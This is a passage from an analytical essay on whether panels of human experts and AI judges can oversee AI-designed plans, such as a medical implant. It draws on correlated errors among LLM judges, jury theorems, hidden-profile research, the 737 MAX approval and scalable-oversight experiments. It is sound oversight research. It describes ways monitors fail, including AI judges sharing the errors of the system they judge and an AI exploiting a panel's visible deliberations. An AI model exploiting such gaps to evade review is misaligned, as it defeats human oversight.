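This is only 1.12 times as fast as working without the model. Newer models win more often and so save more time, but $R$ doesn't shrink just because the model improves. As $w$ rises, review takes a larger share of the remaining time, and the pressure to skip it grows.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests are proposed changes to the company's code that colleagues normally review before they take effect. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told several hundred engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests.

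The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

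These percentages don't show how much work went unexamined. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026. The number that received a human comment rose from about 39 to about 65, while the number that didn't quadrupled, from about 61 to about 245. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and handled the extra load by approving others without comment.

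The company's code didn't obviously get worse. The share of changes that engineers later had to reverse stayed flat, and bug fixes didn't become more common after AI-written changes. Perhaps the automated reviewers caught the errors, or the human comments had not been catching many. He and colleagues take the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss many defects and maintenance problems. A flaw that takes a year to appear, like the one in the implant, would also have been easy to miss because the data end in April 2026.

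Software is ahead of most professions in its use of AI, but others also face more work than they can review. *Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) says that one author can now generate more plausible-looking papers in a weekend than a committee can read in a whole reviewing cycle. Reviewers can no longer treat a long, well-written paper as a sign of careful work. OpenAI found that weekly requests per active business user to its most advanced models rose 3.5-fold between April and November 2026, according to Newsroom America.

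He and colleagues recommend that companies plan their capacity for reviewing code as carefully as their capacity for writing it, decide in advance which changes can go ahead without a human reviewer, and keep track of the code that people no longer read. A panel that doesn't decide in advance what to skip will still leave some work unread, but its members' lack of time will determine which parts.

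## When is a group more accurate than its best member?

Individual experts often disagree about AI work, so a manufacturer might ask several of them the same question and pool their answers, for example by a vote or an average. Pooling can make a group more accurate than any of its members, but a simple vote works only if the members make different mistakes and most of them know something about the question. A panel with one specialist per field fails the second condition on almost every question.

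### The jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out the basic case in 1785. Suppose five judges answer a yes-or-no question. Each is right with probability $p$, and they err independently. The majority is right if at least three of them are, which has probability

$$\sum_{i=3}^{5} \binom{5}{i} p^i (1-p)^{5-i}.$$

With $p = 0.7$ this is $0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837$, so the group is right 84% of the time although each member is right only 70% of the time. Nine such judges are right 90% of the time, and the figure approaches 100% as the group grows. With $p = 0.45$, larger groups do worse. Five judges are right 41% of the time, nine are right 38% of the time, and a very large group is almost always wrong.

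Even an expert with a good overall record can do worse than a coin flip on one kind of question. If cardiologists each notice a subtle flaw only 45% of the time, a majority of five misses it 59% of the time, compared with 55% for a single cardiologist.

### Shared errors

Independence is the harder assumption to satisfy. If two judges are each wrong 30% of the time and err independently, both are wrong on $0.3 \times 0.3 = 9\%$ of questions. If their errors instead have a correlation of $\rho = 0.44$, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always err together, both are wrong on $0.09 + 0.44 \times 0.21 \approx 18\%$ of questions. When one is wrong, the other is also wrong about 61% of the time.

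A formula from survey statistics converts this into an effective number of judges. If each judge's error has variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $K$ independent errors has variance $\sigma^2/K$. If every pair has correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average is larger:

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K}\,\big(1 + (K-1)\rho\big), \qquad \text{which equals } \frac{\sigma^2}{K_{\text{eff}}} \text{ if } K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K}{1+(K-1)\rho}.$$

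Nine judges with $\rho = 0.44$ are equivalent to $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.44) \approx 2$ independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind hardly helps, because $K_{\text{eff}}$ cannot exceed $1/\rho$, which is about 2.3 here.

### Panels of AI judges

Companies often use language models to grade the output of other language models, and some use several graders together, hoping their mistakes will cancel out. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) examined whether they do, using nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and four tests of 1,000 questions each.

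| Task | Average error correlation | Effective number of judges | Majority of nine | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| The same task with other sentences (SNLI) | 0.35 | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Which of two explanations fits a story? (AlphaNLI) | 0.33 | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Which of two chatbot answers is better? (RewardBench) | 0.44 | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

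On MNLI, Kohli estimates that the majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time if the models' errors had been independent. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, compared with less than one expected under independence. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. More elaborate ways of combining the votes didn't help much either.

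The last column is a little unfair to the panel, because nobody could have known in advance which model would do best. On MNLI, the vote was still more accurate than picking a model at random, which would have been right about 67.5% of the time.

Stronger models don't seem to solve the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared ten judges built from small open models with three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5). On the same 400 pairs of answers, the ten judges had an error correlation of 0.18 and were equivalent to 3.75 independent judges. The three leading models had a correlation of 0.56 and were equivalent to 1.4. Their correlation barely changed when the researchers adjusted for how difficult the small models found each question, so shared trouble with the hardest questions doesn't seem to explain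 it, and the cause is unknown.

The three leading models are still the better panel. Their majority was right 93% of the time, compared with 60% for the ten small judges (counting ties as wrong). The effective number measures how much the judges duplicate each other, not how accurate they are.

Voting can still help. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check labels for products in online shops, 21 judges counted as only 2.6 independent ones, but the panel was more accurate than any of them. The choice of members matters more than their number. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two members with weaker models that made different mistakes. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.

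Oversight also depends on whether the judges make the same mistakes as the system they are judging. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases that one automated judge had confidently got wrong. The median verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer in 82 of them. If an implant plan contains an error that leading models tend to make, a panel of leading models will probably approve the plan.

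### Experts who learned the same things

Humans may be more independent than models. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges on the three inference tests, about twice the figure for nine models. But the answer key was the majority vote of 100 such annotators, so a mistake that most people make was counted as correct rather than as a shared error. The annotators also weren't specialists, who may have more in common with each other because they attended the same schools and read the same journals.

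Experts can agree even when they trained separately. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, model each judge as someone who weighs several cues, such as a patient's symptoms and test results. Experts from the same school might weight the cues similarly, which makes their verdicts more alike, but Broomell and Budescu found that the correlation among the cues themselves was central. If a patient's breathlessness, swollen ankles and fatigue all suggest heart failure, doctors from different schools will probably make that diagnosis, and they will all be wrong if the real cause is kidney disease. Recruiting from several schools would therefore remove only some of the shared errors.

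*An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts* (Wilson, 2017) found direct evidence of dependence in a large collection of studies in which experts estimated unknown quantities, such as the risk of an industrial accident. Correlations between experts were more common than correlations between one expert's answers to different questions. In the studies where experts were correlated, forecasts improved when the method of combining judgements accounted for the correlation.

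*Tool and Trainer?* (2025) shows how much such dependence can reduce the gain from voting. People diagnosing cancer without AI help were right 67.8% of the time on average, and majority votes by simulated committees were right 70.5% of the time. With independent errors, the jury theorem gives 75.6% for three members, so the committees got about a third of the possible gain. Kohli's AI panel got about a sixth on MNLI, but the comparison is loose because the tasks and panel sizes differ.

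### One specialist and four outsiders

Even perfectly independent errors don't make voting suitable for a panel with one member per field. Suppose the implant panel has to decide whether the coating will cause clots. The materials scientist is right 95% of the time, and the other four members can only guess. If the materials scientist is right, the majority is right when at least two of the four guess correctly, which has probability 11/16. If the materials scientist is wrong, at least three must guess correctly, which has probability 5/16. The majority is therefore right with probability

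$$0.95 \times \tfrac{11}{16} + 0.05 \times \tfrac{5}{16} \approx 0.67.$$

The materials scientist alone would be right 95% of the time. The vote gets less accurate as the panel gets broader, and is right 61% of the time with ten guessers and 56% with forty. This panel has coverage, since it includes someone who can judge the coating, but it fails because it gives every member's vote equal weight.

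Pooling specialists' answers can add depth. If three materials scientists are each right 95% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right 99.3% of the time. Breadth requires routing each question to the right specialist. A well-organised panel would do both, sending the coating question to the materials scientists and pooling their answers.

Weighted voting makes the choice between the two less arbitrary. If judges err independently, the most accurate rule for a yes-or-no question on which neither answer is likelier in advance is to give each vote the weight

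$$w = \log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $p$ is that judge's accuracy on this kind of question. Someone who guesses has $p = 0.5$ and gets a weight of zero, so the weighted vote becomes routing. A materials scientist with $p = 0.95$ gets 2.94. Outsiders who are right 60% of the time get 0.41 each, so it would take eight of them, all in agreement, to overrule the specialist. But if the outsiders are right 80% of the time, they get 1.39 each and three are enough. A panel should therefore defer when one member knows far more than the rest, and vote when several members know nearly as much.

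### Knowing whom to defer to

To set these weights, someone has to know how accurate each member is on each kind of question. Job titles are a reasonable start, since a materials scientist is a better judge of coatings than a patent lawyer, but they help less in choosing between two materials scientists. Stated confidence is another guide, but an overconfident expert may sound surer than a careful one.

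The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a method that tests experts instead. Before giving their opinions on the real questions, experts answer test questions whose answers the organisers know. Each question asks for a quantity, such as the percentage of patients who return to hospital within a year of a particular operation. The expert gives three numbers: a low value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value that it is equally likely to fall above or below, and a high value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

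Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one correct answer fall below the low value, nine between the low and middle values, nine between the middle and high values, and one above the high value. Suppose the actual counts are 3, 7, 7 and 3. A well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly about 10% of the time, so the calibration score is about 0.1. An expert with counts of 6, 4, 4 and 6 gave ranges that were much too narrow, and scores about one in a million.

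Experts could do well on calibration by giving uselessly wide ranges, so Cooke also scores how informative the ranges are. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if calibration falls below a cutoff. Calibration scores vary far more than information scores, so an expert can't make up for poor calibration by giving narrow ranges.

The test questions have to resemble the real ones, so each field needs its own set. If the implant panel used one mixed set, the statistician would get a single weight that was far too low for questions about trial sizes and far too high for questions about coatings. Luck also affects the scores. Across past studies, experts' scores differ by more than chance alone would produce, but chance could explain the differences when health studies and policy studies are analyzed separately.

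Sometimes it is best to check a source instead of asking a person. *JuryProbe* (2026) proposes this for AI panels that check factual claims. When a panel accepts a claim but its agreement seems likely to reflect shared errors, a separate step checks the claim against evidence, because another vote by similar judges would probably repeat the mistake.

### Pooled diagnoses

Medicine has the best evidence on pooling, because researchers can collect many doctors' independent opinions on a case and compare them with a known answer. Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, used 16,813 readings of 182 mammograms by 101 radiologists. The average radiologist recalled 76% of the women who had cancer and 34% of those who didn't. Groups of five could recall 86% of the women with cancer without recalling many more of those without it, or recall only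 23% of the women without cancer while catching about as many cancers. On average, groups also did better than their best member, though adding radiologists beyond nine helped little.

Wolf and colleagues changed the number of votes needed to recall a patient to choose between catching more cancers and causing fewer false alarms. Pooling helps if that threshold, as a share of the group, lies between the radiologists' average rates of false and correct recalls. The same adjustment would help with the subtle flaw that a cardiologist notices 45% of the time. Suppose cardiologists also object to 5% of sound plans, and their errors are independent. Requiring two objections from a panel of five, instead of three, raises the chance of catching the flaw from 41% to 74%, and the panel still rejects only about 2% of sound plans.

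A later study of more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer, described in Max Planck Society's *Diagnoses*, found that groups of doctors beat their best member only when the doctors are similarly accurate. Otherwise it is better to rely on the best doctor. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* reports the same pattern for images of the lower spine. This pattern is consistent with the example of one specialist and four outsiders.

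A result in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) seems to contradict this. The study pooled diagnoses of 1,572 online teaching cases. Each doctor or medical student ranked possible diagnoses, and a program combined the lists, giving more weight to higher-ranked diagnoses. A list counted as correct if the right diagnosis was in its top three. Individuals were correct 62.5% of the time and groups of nine 85.6%. On 166 cases in their own specialty, specialists were correct 66.3% of the time. On the same cases, pairs of people from outside the specialty were correct 77.7% of the time, and groups of nine outsiders 85.5%.

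The outsiders in this study, though, were individually correct on 63.9% of the specialist cases, almost as often as the specialists. With such a small difference in skill, the outsiders' pooled answers should be more accurate than a single specialist's. The difference would be much larger for a statistician asked about a coating than for a general physician asked about a heart.

It also helped that the question was open-ended. A doctor can be wrong about a breathless patient in dozens of ways, so the wrong answers are spread across many diagnoses, and the right one can get the most support even if most of the group misses it. But when a panel votes on whether a plan is safe, all the wrong votes support the same answer. Asking each member to name the plan's most likely flaw would use the group better, at least for flaws that several members can see.

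### Doctors and AI together

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, PNAS, 2025) added language models to groups of doctors. The study used 2,133 written cases with 40,762 diagnoses from physicians, and had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, diagnose the same cases. A program standardised the disease names and combined the lists of diagnoses, giving more weight to more accurate sources. Groups that included both doctors and models diagnosed more accurately than individual doctors, single models, groups of only doctors, and groups of only models.

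Individually, the models diagnosed better than the physicians, and the five models combined outperformed 85% of the physicians. Adding a physician still helped because physicians made different mistakes from the models. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. In those cases, a single physician listed it 30% to 38% of the time, and a group of five physicians listed it 55% to 65% of the time. The models agreed with each other more than with the physicians, especially when the models were wrong.

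These models were already old when the study appeared, and newer ones probably leave fewer errors for doctors to correct. The cases were also written exercises that an editorial board had selected, and Zöller and colleagues expect smaller gains in real clinics. The study is still good evidence that a few humans can add something to an AI panel that more AI judges would not.

### Does diversity beat ability?

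A more ambitious claim is that a varied group can beat one made up entirely of the best individuals. Lu Hong and Scott Page made it in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), and people have since cited it in debates about hiring, science and democracy.

*Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) describes and replicates the simulation behind it. Each problem is a loop of 2,000 points with random heights from 1 to 100, where higher points are better solutions. An agent has three step lengths, such as 4, 12 and 5. It tries each in turn, moves whenever the new point is higher, and stops when none of its steps reaches a higher point. In a group, each agent continues from where the last one stopped, and they take turns until none of them can find a higher point.

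Over 1,000 random landscapes, groups of nine randomly chosen agents reached an average height of 94.8, and groups of the nine agents that did best alone reached 92.5. The random group did better 97.6% of the time. The best agents tended to have the same step lengths, so they got stuck in the same places.

Hong and Page also offered a theorem to explain the result. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson objects that the theorem is false as stated and trivial once corrected. The theorem assumes that no agent always finds the highest point alone and that, wherever one agent gets stuck, another can make progress. A large enough random group will almost certainly include every type of agent, and such a group always succeeds. The theorem also relies on a pool large enough to contain many copies of the best agent, which Thompson points out is unlike real hiring. The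 "best" group then consists only of those copies, which all get stuck at the same points.

Thompson also argues that the simulation shows the benefits of randomness, not diversity. In Thompson's own runs, groups chosen to be as diverse as possible did worse than the typical random group.

Defenders have answered some of these criticisms. According to Grim and colleagues, Page showed in 2015 that the error in the theorem is easy to repair, and Daniel Kuehn argued in 2017 that the other criticisms do little to undermine political theorists' use of the result. Grim and colleagues also report that some kinds of diverse group regularly beat random ones, contrary to what Thompson found.

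Grim and colleagues raise their own objection, which is more relevant to panels. On a random landscape, an agent that does best on one problem has no advantage on the next, so the "best" agents are only lucky. They made the landscapes smoother, so that nearby points had similar heights and skill carried over between problems. Groups of experts then typically beat diverse groups. Changing how the agents worked together, or how many step lengths were available, could also change which group won. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models can't reliably show when.

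A more basic limitation for oversight is that every agent in the simulation sees the exact height of each point it tries, so none mistakes a worse solution for a better one. The model is about finding good solutions, whereas a panel's main difficulty is recognising them. It gives some reason to use a varied team to design an implant, but little reason to expect a varied panel to notice a flaw in the design.

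### Kasparov versus the World

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played a game against the World, a team that anyone could join. Each side had 24 hours per move, and the World played whichever move got the most votes. About 50,000 people from more than 75 countries voted, typically more than 5,000 on each move. Microsoft, the sponsor, appointed four strong teenage players to advise the voters.

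Many of the voters were poor players. On one move, 2.4% of the votes were for illegal moves. But the World resigned only after 62 moves, and Kasparov said he often couldn't tell who was winning. He later said he had put more effort into this game than into any other.

One of the advisers, 15-year-old Irina Krush, did much of the coordination. Krush took part in the public forum, corresponded with stronger players and maintained a public analysis tree, which recorded possible moves, the replies to them and the best arguments about each. People could build on each other's analysis instead of repeating it, and useful ideas were more likely to spread. On move 10, Krush proposed a new move that Kasparov called great. From then until move 50, the World always played what Krush recommended, even when the other three advisers disagreed.

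One reading is that this game was a mass collaboration. Krush acknowledged many people's contributions, and grandmasters such as Alexander Khalifman increasingly contributed their ideas through her analysis. None of the contributors was as strong as Kasparov, but together they gave him an extremely difficult game. Former champion Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten a much less coordinated World team in an earlier game, which suggests that voting alone wasn't enough.

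The other reading is that Kasparov faced a small team of experts and a large number of people who followed its advice. Kasparov said he was really playing Krush's management team. A few strong players with a day per move can consult books, move pieces around on a board and use computers, which removes much of a champion's usual advantage. The thousands of weak voters may have done little harm because they disagreed with each other. If 2,500 people choose at random among 30 moves, each move gets about 83 votes, so another 2,500 who follow one adviser easily decide the result.

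The two readings are compatible. Many people supplied ideas, a few experts tested them, and most voters deferred to the person who seemed to understand the position best. In effect, the vote handed the decision to that person. Kasparov thought the balance swung decisively in his favour only after move 51, just after the World's long run of following Krush ended. That timing fits with deference having helped, though one game can't establish it.

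The World probably played better than the result suggests, because its forum and analysis tree were public and Kasparov read them. He could see which replies his opponents had considered and which lines worried them, while they knew nothing of his plans. A panel would have the same handicap if the AI system it was judging could read its discussions.

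## What do specialists miss between their fields?

The argument for panels assumes that a plan is sound if all its parts are sound. The implant plan is a counterexample because it is flawed even though the materials scientist and the software engineer are each right to approve their own part. To find the flaw, someone has to connect how the coating stiffens with the software's factory settings.

Pairs of fields multiply much faster than the panel grows, and triples faster still. Twenty fields have

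$$\binom{20}{2} = 190 \text{ pairs} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \binom{20}{3} = 1{,}140 \text{ triples}.$$

Few people are expert in any given pair of fields. Suppose a manufacturer can call on 1,000 specialists in each of twenty fields, and one in 20 of them has mastered a second field. That makes 1,000 people spread across 190 pairs, or about five per pair. If one in 400 has mastered a third field, there are only 50 such people, so at least 1,090 of the 1,140 possible combinations of three fields have no expert. Real expertise is also spread unevenly. Many statisticians know some medicine, but very few patent lawyers know much about coatings.

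Most pairs don't matter. Patent law has little to do with how the sensor's signal becomes a pressure reading. A panel could instead ask each specialist to list what their part takes for granted about everyone else's, since twenty lists are much easier to check than 190 pairs. The software engineer would write that the sensor's response to pressure never changes, and the panel would send that line to the materials scientist, who would object. This works for assumptions that people know they are making, but an engineer who has only worked with stable sensors might not think to write down that the response stays the same.

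### Facts that only one person knows

Specialists may not discover such problems just by talking to each other. Psychologists have studied a simple version of this since the 1980s, using group decisions called hidden profiles. In a hidden profile, the best option looks bad to each member of the group, and the members can identify it only by combining what they know.

In the original experiment, Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, had groups of four students choose among three invented candidates for student body president. There were 16 facts about each candidate, which other students had rated beforehand as good, bad or neutral. Some groups read everything. In others, each member read only ten facts per candidate, but the four members together had all 16. This is how the facts were divided in one version, leaving out the neutral ones:

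| | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the facts | 8 good, 4 bad | 4 good, 4 bad | 4 good, 4 bad |
| What each member read | 2 good, 4 bad | 4 good, 1 bad | 1 good, 1 bad |

Everyone in the group knew all of candidate A's faults and all of candidate B's merits. Each member also knew two of A's eight merits, which nobody else knew, and one of B's four faults. A was the best candidate on the full evidence, but B looked best to each member. The group could correct this just by reading out what each member knew.

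When the facts were divided among members, only 18% of groups chose A, compared with 83% when everyone had all the facts. The 18% figure includes a second version in which members tended to arrive disagreeing about B and C, which Stasser and Titus had thought might lead to a fuller exchange. They tested what people remembered afterwards and found that discussion tended to preserve the members' distorted pictures of the candidates.

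Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose each person who knows a fact mentions it with probability $r$, independently of the others. If $n$ people know it, the group hears it with probability

$$1-(1-r)^n.$$

If each of four members independently mentions a fact they know with probability $r = 0.3$, a fact that all four know comes up 76% of the time, and a fact that only one knows comes up 30% of the time. The problem is worse because people also tend to bring up facts that support the option they already prefer.

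On a panel with one specialist per field, almost every technical fact is known to only one person. Finding the flaw in the implant takes two of these facts, so with $r = 0.3$ both come up $0.3 \times 0.3 = 9\%$ of the time. The real figure is probably higher, because hearing about the stiffening might prompt the engineer to mention the software's constants. But someone still has to notice that the two facts conflict. In the student experiment, good points about a candidate were obviously good, but "the coating stiffens slightly" doesn't sound like a problem with the software.

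*Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 hidden-profile studies, with 3,189 groups. Groups mentioned far more of the facts everyone knew than of the facts only one member knew, by about two standard deviations. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups in which everyone had full information. It made no difference whether groups talked in person or online.

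### What helps groups share

The most useful finding for a panel is that good decisions depend on how many of the privately held facts come up at all. Lu and colleagues found that this predicted good decisions better than the share of the discussion spent on such facts. In *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), groups of three had to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. They spent more time on facts they all knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. So a panel needn't worry much about repeating shared facts as long as it also gets through the facts that only some members know.

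Paying people to choose well doesn't seem to be enough. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* reports that groups with financial incentives and a common goal still chose the worse option most of the time. How people understand the task may matter more. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, student groups that believed they had enough evidence to solve a murder mystery did better than groups that thought they could only make a judgement. This is another reason for a panel to ask what is wrong with a plan instead of whether it is safe.

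Assigning someone to attack the group's favourite option also helps. According to *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups that did this made better decisions than groups that discussed freely, but had more personal conflict. The benefit may shrink when it is harder to work out the best option by combining what members separately know.

Unlike these students, who generally had no idea who knew what, a panel knows to ask the materials scientist about materials. People also tend to volunteer more of what only they know when their group already regards them as experts. But later experiments suggest that nearly half of groups would fail to solve a hidden profile even if they exchanged every relevant fact, because people judge new facts by how well they fit their initial preference. A specialist who has already approved a part might explain away a colleague's worry in the same way, so it would be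 better to exchange facts before anyone gives a verdict.

### Funding panels and work that crosses fields

Science funders have long asked people from different fields to judge proposals that span those fields. Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016), in *Nature*, analysed all 18,476 proposals submitted to a large Australian research programme over five years. They adapted a measure of biodiversity to score how many fields each proposal drew on, how evenly it drew on them, and how far apart they were. Proposals with higher scores were less likely to be funded, even after adjustment for the number of collaborators, the main field and the type of institution.

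This doesn't show that the reviewers were wrong, since proposals that cross fields might be weaker on average. In a British study, Sun, Livan and colleagues (2021) used 44,419 research grants to compare researchers whose funding crossed fields with similar specialists. The researchers who crossed fields had less impact at first but eventually won more grants and more money. They may have got better at writing proposals, or reviewers may have come to trust them. The sample also included only people who had won at least one grant.

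The Australian result is better evidence that oversight panels would raise false alarms than that they would miss flaws. A proposal that crosses four fields has to satisfy four sets of standards, and a reviewer who finds part of it unfamiliar may mark it down to be safe. A safety panel that behaved like this would reject a lot of good plans, and it wouldn't necessarily be any better at finding the one in which the coating interferes with the software.

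### How regulators approved the 737 MAX

A dangerous interaction in the Boeing 737 MAX got past a divided review. The aircraft's new engines tended to push the nose up when it was already flying at a steep angle to the oncoming air. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose back down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS relied on a sensor to measure that angle. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, the left-hand sensor read much too high, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

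The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had approved the aircraft, asked experts from NASA, nine other aviation authorities and its own staff to find out how. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) gives their findings. The US accident investigators, the NTSB, looked at Boeing's simulator tests in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019).

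Many people had examined parts of the problem:

| What they examined | Who did it | What they left out |
|---|---|---|
| How pilots respond if MCAS activates by mistake | Pilots in a Boeing simulator | The other alarms that a faulty sensor sets off |
| Failures of the angle sensors | Boeing engineers | MCAS, because they didn't update the analysis after adding it |
| The safety of the MCAS software | Boeing's engineers for that system | The later version, which also worked at low speeds |
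| Boeing's safety documents on MCAS | The FAA at first, then Boeing employees acting for the FAA | A safety assessment of MCAS as one complete function |
| What training pilots needed | An FAA board | The details of MCAS, which no longer appeared in the draft pilots' manual |

The simulator tests show how the gap arose. Boeing assumed that a pilot would take one second to notice a fault and three more to react. At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS would move the stabiliser by $4 \times 0.27 \approx 1.1$ degrees before the pilot stepped in, which a pilot could easily correct. The pilots in the simulator felt the controls get heavier and saw the nose drop, and they had nothing else to deal with. But a faulty sensor that triggers MCAS also makes the control column shake to warn of a stall, and sets off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The NTSB notes that Boeing didn't simulate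 these effects because it was testing how pilots responded to MCAS, whatever had triggered it.

On the first flight that crashed, MCAS initially ran for ten seconds and later activated more than 20 times in six minutes. Boeing had assumed that the crew would fully correct each activation, so it had concluded that repeated activations were no worse than one.

This is close to the definition of a cross-field error. Sensor specialists had judged that crews could cope with the confusing alarms a bad reading causes, and flight-control specialists had judged that crews could cope with an unexpected movement of the stabiliser. Both judgements could be reasonable, but MCAS made a single fault cause both problems at once. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that adding MCAS had invalidated older assumptions about how crews respond to a faulty angle sensor, and that nobody had fully assessed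 the crews' workload.

Boeing wrote down its assumptions, but in separate documents that weren't clearly connected to the requirements they affected. Some FAA staff also knew about MCAS. But according to the review, the information and discussions were "so fragmented and were delivered to disconnected groups" that it was hard to see the system's implications. The reviewers thought that if the FAA's technical staff had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have asked for further analysis, which would probably have exposed one of the system's main dangers. So besides listing assumptions, someone needs to send each one to the right person, and do it again when the design changes.

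### How far the comparison goes

The 737 MAX is weaker evidence about panels judging AI than it may seem, because many of its reviewers worked for Boeing, the company seeking approval. About 1,500 Boeing employees belonged to the organisation that acted for the FAA, while the FAA office that supervised them had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees. A panel of independent specialists who could see the whole plan would have had a much better chance of finding the problem.

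Specialists could also have seen some of the flaws from within a single field. MCAS acted on one sensor at a time without comparing it with the other, and a specialist in flight controls could have objected to that without knowing anything about pilots. The FAA also had very few specialists in how people interact with machines.

This approval is also an unrepresentative example, since people investigated it in such detail only because the aircraft crashed. Aviation's divided reviews usually work. The letter accompanying the review gives a recent worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. But aviation reached that record by learning from decades of accidents with fairly similar aircraft, whereas the panel might be judging the first implant of its kind, designed by a system whose mistakes nobody has much experience with.

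### A generalist with an assistant

The obvious reply is that a panel could add a generalist who is responsible for how the parts fit together. The Joint Authorities Technical Review similarly recommended that regulators evaluate how every change affects the whole aircraft, and that manufacturers have safety staff who are independent of the designers.

The generalist's job is to find places where one field's claim depends on another's and take the question to both specialists. The generalist shouldn't try to decide whether the coating is safe. Outsiders did only slightly better than guessing on GPQA, even with web access, and there is no reason to think a generalist would do much better. An AI assistant could help a lot to find these dependencies. The generalist could ask it which parts of the plan would be affected if the coating became stiffer, and within a minute get an answer that covers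 all five fields. If the assistant suggests a connection that doesn't exist, the specialists lose some time, and if it misses one, the panel is no worse off than before, as long as people keep looking.

There is some evidence that people can get good answers from an assistant they can't fully trust. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, using an experimental design called sandwiching that the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra had proposed. In sandwiching, the model knows more than the people using it but less than a group of experts. The people try to get reliable answers from the model without the experts' help, and the experts' standard is used only to measure how well they did.

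The participants answered two kinds of multiple-choice questions. MMLU questions came from school, university and professional exams. QuALITY questions were about a story of roughly 5,000 words, which participants had five minutes to read. They could chat with an assistant that was often wrong.

| | MMLU | QuALITY with a time limit |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, at its best | 66% | 67% |
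| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Weighted vote of four people with the model | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People and the model together did better than either did alone. The participants learned to trust the assistant on single facts but not on long chains of reasoning. They asked it for several relevant facts before showing it the whole problem, and sometimes restarted the conversation and asked about each option separately to check that its answers were consistent. A generalist could use the same tactics on an implant plan.

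The experiment was small, with 100 questions per condition and results from four people per task. Bowman and colleagues excluded one participant from each task who had scored higher alone than the model, because the design requires people who know less than the model. They also told participants the right answer after each question, feedback a real panel wouldn't have.

The participants' overconfidence is more worrying. On MMLU, the group gave its maximum confidence, 99%, to 84 of the 100 answers, but only 81% of those were right. It was this confident in about 16 of its 22 mistakes, so rechecking the answers it was less sure of would have caught only about a quarter of them.

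The 2022 assistant also reasoned poorly by later standards, so the people had something obvious to add. By 2026, the assistant would often reason better than the people.

### When people add something to a stronger AI

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied an AI fact-checker that was already better than the people in the study at judging whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. Careful human checks supplied the right answers for 1,918 sentences. The AI searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its most common verdict was its answer, and the share of attempts that gave that verdict was its confidence. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual online workers and 80.6% for their majority vote.

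The researchers then used the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and the workers' majority vote otherwise. The workers got 280 sentences, about 15% of the total. On those the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, and the workers 71.3%. The change in overall accuracy was therefore

$$\frac{280}{1918} \times (71.3 - 60.5) \approx 1.6 \text{ percentage points},$$

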